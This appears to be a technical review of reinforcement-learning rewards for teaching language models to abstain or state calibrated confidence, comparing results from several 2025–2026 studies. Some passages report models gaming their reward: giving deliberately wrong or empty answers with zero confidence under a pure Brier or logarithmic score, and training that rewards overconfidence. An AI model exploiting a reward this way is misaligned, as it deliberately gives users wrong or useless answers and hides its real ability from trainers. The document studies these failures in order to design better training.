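Stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the penalty by 0.08 on each correct answer and raises it by 0.32 on each wrong one. With stated confidence c and accuracy q, the average penalty is (c − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals q, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

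Adding 1 for a correct answer gives a reward of Y − (Y − c)², which equals a ternary reward averaged over all abstention thresholds from 0 to 1. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the version that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining at threshold t. A model that states confidence c answers at every threshold up to c and abstains at every higher one, and averaging its rewards gives Y − (Y − c)². Training a confidence this way therefore trains for every penalty at once, and the designer can choose λ afterwards.

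### Removing the choice behind the collapse

Under the ternary reward, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty both shrink as the model stops answering. Che and colleagues propose training a stated confidence instead, because the model then has no abstain option to get stuck in. The Brier term moves the stated confidence c toward q, the probability of a correct answer, with a gradient of 2(q − c). At c = 0 and q = 0.3 the gradient is 0.6, so training moves the model away from reporting zero confidence. Every response also contains an answer to grade, so training keeps producing evidence of what the model can do.

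Confidence training can't supply a signal that the model lacks. In the earlier mix of 80% hard questions with 25% accuracy and 20% easy ones with 95%, a model that couldn't tell them apart would report the average accuracy, 0.39, on every question, and a threshold of 0.82 would hide every answer. But the model would keep answering in training, so it could still learn the difference, and the developer could lower the threshold without retraining.

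Che and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation at λ = 4.5, with a weak, medium or strong confidence signal. The best policy answered 3.5%, 25.9% and 46.9% of questions, respectively. Confidence training came close, at 3.4%, 24.6% and 44.2%, while abstention training ended up answering no questions in all three cases.

This protection depends on the reward changing with the stated confidence c across its whole range. When Che and colleagues made the Brier reward constant below the threshold, the learned confidence got stuck at the threshold. A similar problem can arise when the model writes its confidence as text, because a number it almost never writes gets almost no reinforcement. They expect this to do little harm, since language models usually start out overconfident.

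### Why correctness must outweigh the Brier term

A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. The reward therefore needs a separate bonus α for correct answers. The table gives the average of α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)² for a model that reports its confidence honestly.

| Accuracy q | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
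| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With α = 0, a model that gets 30% of its answers right can raise its reward from 0.79 to 1 by getting them all wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. With α = 1, higher accuracy always increases the reward, but going from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01. At that setting, if every response in a group reports a confidence of 0, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the group gives no training signal. Che and colleagues therefore require α to be above 1, and they used 2 in their experiments.

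*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses α = 1 and proves that the reward is still highest for the most accurate answer with an honest confidence. The two results are compatible, because at α = 1 the reward is flat near zero accuracy but not highest there. But when Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued with the Brier term alone (α = 0), its accuracy fell to zero, and it wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

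They also tested the logarithmic score, which penalizes a confident error without limit. At α = 1 and 20% accuracy, reporting confidence honestly earns −0.30 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. In a small guessing task that allowed an invalid answer, the model trained on this score gave the invalid answer nearly every time. On HotpotQA it behaved normally and got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

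### The confidence runs on language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same question mix that had made it stop answering under the ternary reward. They again used leave-one-out advantages, with three random seeds. The share of easy questions on which the model's stated confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. By the end of a single run with the 7B model, confidence passed the threshold on 98% of easy questions, accuracy was 94% and the Brier score was 0.05.

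The 1.5B model's Brier score is less impressive than its other results. If the score covers the same questions as the accuracy figure, stating a confidence of 0.69 on every question would have scored 0.21.

Both models' confidence came from a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal state after it has read the question, rather than from anything the model wrote. Che and colleagues name the probe as the main limit on the 1.5B results. They also cite evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. So these runs support the training signal, but they don't show that a model will learn to write a trustworthy confidence number.

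### Does group normalization distort this reward too?

Group normalization can badly distort a model's stated confidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict chance events. Each group contains several predictions for one event, all graded against the same recorded outcome. Suppose the event has a 70% chance, and half the predictions in a group are 0.7 and the other half are 0.9.

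| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Mean-centred advantage of 0.9 | Normalized advantage of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 30% | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

The honest prediction gets a higher average reward, but normalization reinforces the overconfident one. As with the erased penalty, each group here has only two reward values, so normalization removes the size of the gap between them. The more extreme prediction gets the higher reward whenever the more likely outcome occurs.

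Groups with many different predictions have a similar bias. When most predictions are above 0.5, their rewards vary more if the event does not happen. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the updates that would correct overconfidence. The bias grows as the predictions become more extreme.

Bereket and Leskovec tested this with a tiny model on artificial data and with Qwen3-4B on real gene experiments. Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened.

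| Advantage | Artificial data | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with group normalization | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| Mean-centred | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

On the artificial data, the normalized version ended up predicting 0.01 or 0.99 for everything. Its accuracy at a 0.5 cutoff matched the others', so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. These runs used the logarithmic score. For the Brier score, Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages and found a similar bias, but did not train a model with that score.

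When a model reports confidence in its own answers, Che and colleagues expect a much smaller bias, proportional to 1/G. That holds if the responses in a group are right or wrong independently, because luck then has little effect on the standard deviation of a large group. But models often give the same answer every time. Suppose a model can't tell ten questions apart and always gets the same seven right and the other three wrong, so it should report 0.7 on all ten. Each group is then all correct or all wrong, so the calculation for chance events applies unchanged, and a larger group doesn't reduce the bias. Not dividing by the standard deviation removes the bias in both cases.

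### Confidence in words

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer, discuss its doubts and then state its confidence as a number. They used GRPO but only mean-centred the advantages, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics and tried two rewards. They used PPO for the Brier reward. The other reward gives more weight to very low and very high thresholds, and they found GRPO more stable for it. The table compares each run with training on correctness alone.

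| Run | Advantage | Test | Accuracy, correctness only → with confidence | Calibration error, correctness only → with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Mean-centred | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Mean-centred | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Wu and colleagues, Brier | PPO | BeyondAIME | 36.1% → 39.5% | 0.56 → 0.18 |
| Wu and colleagues, extreme thresholds | GRPO | BeyondAIME | 36.1% → 36.4% | 0.56 → 0.17 |

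Accuracy barely changed or rose slightly, and calibration improved a lot. The last row is surprising given the results on chance events. If that run kept GRPO's usual division, normalization does not always ruin the calibration of stated confidence. The gain also depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues lowered calibration error only from 0.36 to 0.23.

The confidences are much less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. On six datasets unlike the HotpotQA training data, the Qwen2.5-7B model's average error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics model on SimpleQA, where it got 5.8% of the questions right. The Brier version's error was 0.46, down from 0.82 for the untrained model, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would still have given wrong answers to at least 40% of all the questions.

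Stated confidences can also be coarse. When He and colleagues trained a model with the method of Damani and colleagues, every confidence it stated had one decimal place, so a threshold of 0.75 had the same effect as one of 0.8. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same tendency toward round numbers and a training method that encourages more varied ones.

A second model can supply the confidence instead. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the correctness-trained model was right. Its error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, but this approach requires running two large models. Wu and colleagues used PPO's value model, which GRPO lacks, in the same way. They got their lowest error on BeyondAIME, 0.06, but an error of 0.67 on SimpleQA.

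### Stating the threshold in the prompt

He and colleagues keep abstention as an action but put the threshold t in each prompt, so that one model can serve users with different needs. This worked with mean-centred advantages but not with group normalization, which Wu and colleagues had used in the first attempt. Doubling the group size to 16 did not make the normalized version work.

Mean-centred advantages keep the full size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so groups with high thresholds can dominate the updates. To counter this, all three rewards were multiplied by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the threshold unchanged, and b was raised from 0 to 1 during training. At t = 0.9, this reduces the penalty from 9 to 0.9. With b fixed at 0, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply, and with b fixed at 1, the model did not learn to distinguish the thresholds.

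With the full schedule, Qwen3-4B-Base abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. The largest shortfalls were on obscure factual questions.

They also compared abstention training with confidence training, using mean-centred advantages for both. At each threshold t, a correct answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, and they averaged the scores over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. Confidence training scored higher with the 4B model (0.235 versus 0.214), but abstention training scored higher with a 30B model (0.261 versus 0.236). They trained each version only once, so neither approach has a clear lead.

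He and colleagues also report that abstention training produced less overconfidence at 4B. Accuracy fell short of the threshold by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.090 for confidence training. But they count accuracy as zero wherever a model answers nothing. Answering nothing at the 0.9 threshold alone adds exactly 0.09 to the average, which is the confidence-trained model's figure on four of the eight benchmarks. The model probably never stated a confidence of 0.9 on those four, in which case the measure counts its failure to answer as overconfidence.

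### The case for keeping abstention as an action

Users see an abstention directly, but a stated confidence protects them only if they or the software act on it. Someone who reads a wrong answer marked "40%" may still believe it.

Abstaining also requires less precision than stating a confidence. The model only has to judge whether its chance of being right is above one threshold, so confusing a 10% chance with a 30% chance doesn't matter when the threshold is 0.5. A stated confidence that is wrong by 0.2 on unfamiliar questions can put many answers on the wrong side of a threshold. An abstention policy can also fail on unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't need a separate rule to turn a number into a decision. At 30B, the model that He and colleagues trained to abstain could also be made more cautious than the one trained to state a confidence.

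Confidence training also makes responses longer, since the model has to write an answer even when the software will hide it. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model averaged 249 tokens per response, compared with 92 after training on correctness alone. Leaving out the discussion of doubts cut the average from 249 to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09.

Damani and colleagues tested an abstention reward equivalent to λ = 1 and found a calibration error of 0.31. But they measured it by telling the model never to abstain and asking for a confidence it had not been trained to state, so the result is little evidence of how well the model abstains. They also share the concern that abstaining keeps a model from learning hard questions, and they consider abstention rewards better suited to teaching a model to abstain than to raising its accuracy.
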